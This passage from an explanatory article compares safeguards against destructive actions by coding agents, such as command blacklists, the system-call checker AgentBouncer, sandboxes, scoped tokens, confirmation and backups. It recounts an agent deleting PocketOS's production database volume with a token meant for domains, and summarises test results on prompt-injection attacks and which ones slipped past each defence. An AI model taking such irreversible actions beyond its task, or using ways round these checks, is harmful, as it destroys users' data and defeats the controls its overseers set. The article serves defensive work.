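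Asking a person to approve the deletion might not have prevented it. The agent wrote afterwards that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. A developer who saw a volume identifier and an explanation about fixing staging might have made the same assumption and approved the deletion. The question would have been much more useful if the hook had looked up the volume and displayed "production database" beside the identifier.

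### Can an incomplete list be useful?

A common objection to blacklists is that they can never be complete. There are too many ways to delete data, new tools keep adding more, and the blacklist's author may learn of a gap only after a loss. Broader rules close some gaps but also block harmless commands.

Joos and Pradel found that AgentSpec, a system that checks tool calls against fixed rules, both missed attacks and blocked legitimate work. Its rules had been tuned to the collection of attacks they based their test on. Only 5.88% of attacks succeeded when they were explicit commands added to the task description, but 89.41% succeeded when they were hidden inside a tool. AgentSpec stopped many of the other attacks with a rule that refused every call to `python`, which also kept the agent from testing its own code.

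Developers of command checkers often accept the objection and claim less for their tools. The documentation for shellfirm calls it "a safety net, not a security boundary", meant to "catch mistakes, not malice". oops-guard's developers also describe it as a safety net. An agent that makes an honest mistake has no reason to disguise the command, so it will probably write it in the usual form, which the list's author is most likely to think of.

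This is a good reason to install a short list of common destructive commands, even though a determined attacker could get around it. But that reasoning depends on most accidental deletions taking a familiar form, which the experiments above don't test. PocketOS's agent wasn't trying to evade anything, yet a list limited to Git and file commands would have missed its request.

### Checking what programs do

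AgentBouncer, which Joos and Pradel built, addresses hidden effects by checking *system calls*. These are the requests a running program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file, delete it or connect to a network. The operating system holds each relevant system call until AgentBouncer allows or denies it. A deletion inside a script therefore gets the same check as one the agent requests directly.

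A task produced about 28,000 such decisions on average, too many to send to a language model. AgentBouncer first looks for an earlier decision about the same request, then checks a list of 60 standard permissions, such as reading system libraries. If neither covers the request, it checks whether the model has already approved the whole folder. The model decides the remaining cases, fewer than eight per task, by considering whether the access is safe and whether the task needs it. It denies anything unsafe, and the less necessary a request seems, the more certain the model must be that the request is safe.

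Joos and Pradel tested this with 340 attacks on an agent fixing real software issues. The attacks came through task descriptions, tools, planted scripts and the repository itself. AgentSentinel, in the table below, also monitors what programs do, but kills a program only after the harmful event.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Harmless tool calls that failed because of the defence |
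|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% | — |
| AgentSpec | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| AgentSentinel | 33.82% | 76.47% | 2.48% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |
| AgentBouncer without its language model | 0% | 8.24% | 13.91% |

In the `validate_patch` example, AgentSpec allowed the call, and AgentSentinel reacted after the file was deleted. AgentBouncer denied the deletion and let the rest of the tool run, so the agent completed its task. The last row shows how much AgentBouncer relies on the language model. The standard permissions alone stopped every attack, but they also stopped the agent from changing the source code.

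This protection is slower than a local blacklist. The average time per task rose from 60 to 108 seconds, and the cost of model calls rose by 38%, or about a third of a US cent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used steps that weren't clearly harmful on their own, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. In one kind of attack, the model couldn't see what a program was about to write to a start-up file, and 5 of 20 attempts succeeded.

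These attacks don't test one of AgentBouncer's limitations in preventing accidental destruction. AgentBouncer treats deleting a file as a form of writing, so once the model has approved writing to a whole folder, later deletions in that folder need no further approval. A coding agent has to write to the project, and its mistakes often destroy files there.

AgentBouncer would probably treat a hard reset as a series of ordinary file changes, whereas a blacklist hook can identify it from the command. However, the hook can't detect a deletion inside a script. Using both would cover more than either alone, though Joos and Pradel didn't test that combination.

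### What other safeguards add

A sandbox limits the damage from a command that the blacklist misses. omamori's documentation recommends combining its command checks with a file-system sandbox. If the agent can write only to its project folder, a faulty script can't delete the developer's other files. But the agent can still delete the project, because it needs permission to edit the project's files.

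When a hook misses a request to a remote service, narrow credentials limit what the request can do. Abdelwahab said that a Railway token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a project token can be limited to one environment. A token limited to staging couldn't have deleted PocketOS's production volume. But Crane had created the token to manage web domains. If those domains belonged to the production system, a token limited to production might still have been able to delete its database. Crane therefore asked for tokens that providers can restrict by operation as well as by environment.

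Server-side confirmation, like Railway's delay, applies to every caller. Crane suggested typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. The confirmation has to go through something the agent doesn't control, since an agent that can type the volume's name can confirm its own mistake. Confirmation also interrupts automated jobs that routinely delete volumes. Abdelwahab noted that deployment scripts had long relied on Railway's API carrying out authenticated requests without confirmation.

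Railway's 48-hour delay lets those scripts continue, but someone has to notice the mistake before the delay ends. Crane noticed the PocketOS deletion quickly and, by his account, alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. If the deleted data were an archive that nobody opens for a month, the deletion could become final before anyone noticed.

Separate backups are the last resort when every check has failed. They can't prevent an outage, and they don't include changes made since the last copy. Crane also wanted providers to store backups outside the volume they protect. Railway has since started delaying the deletion of both volumes and backups. A backup also needs its own credential, because storing it elsewhere doesn't protect it from an agent whose token can delete both the database and the backup.
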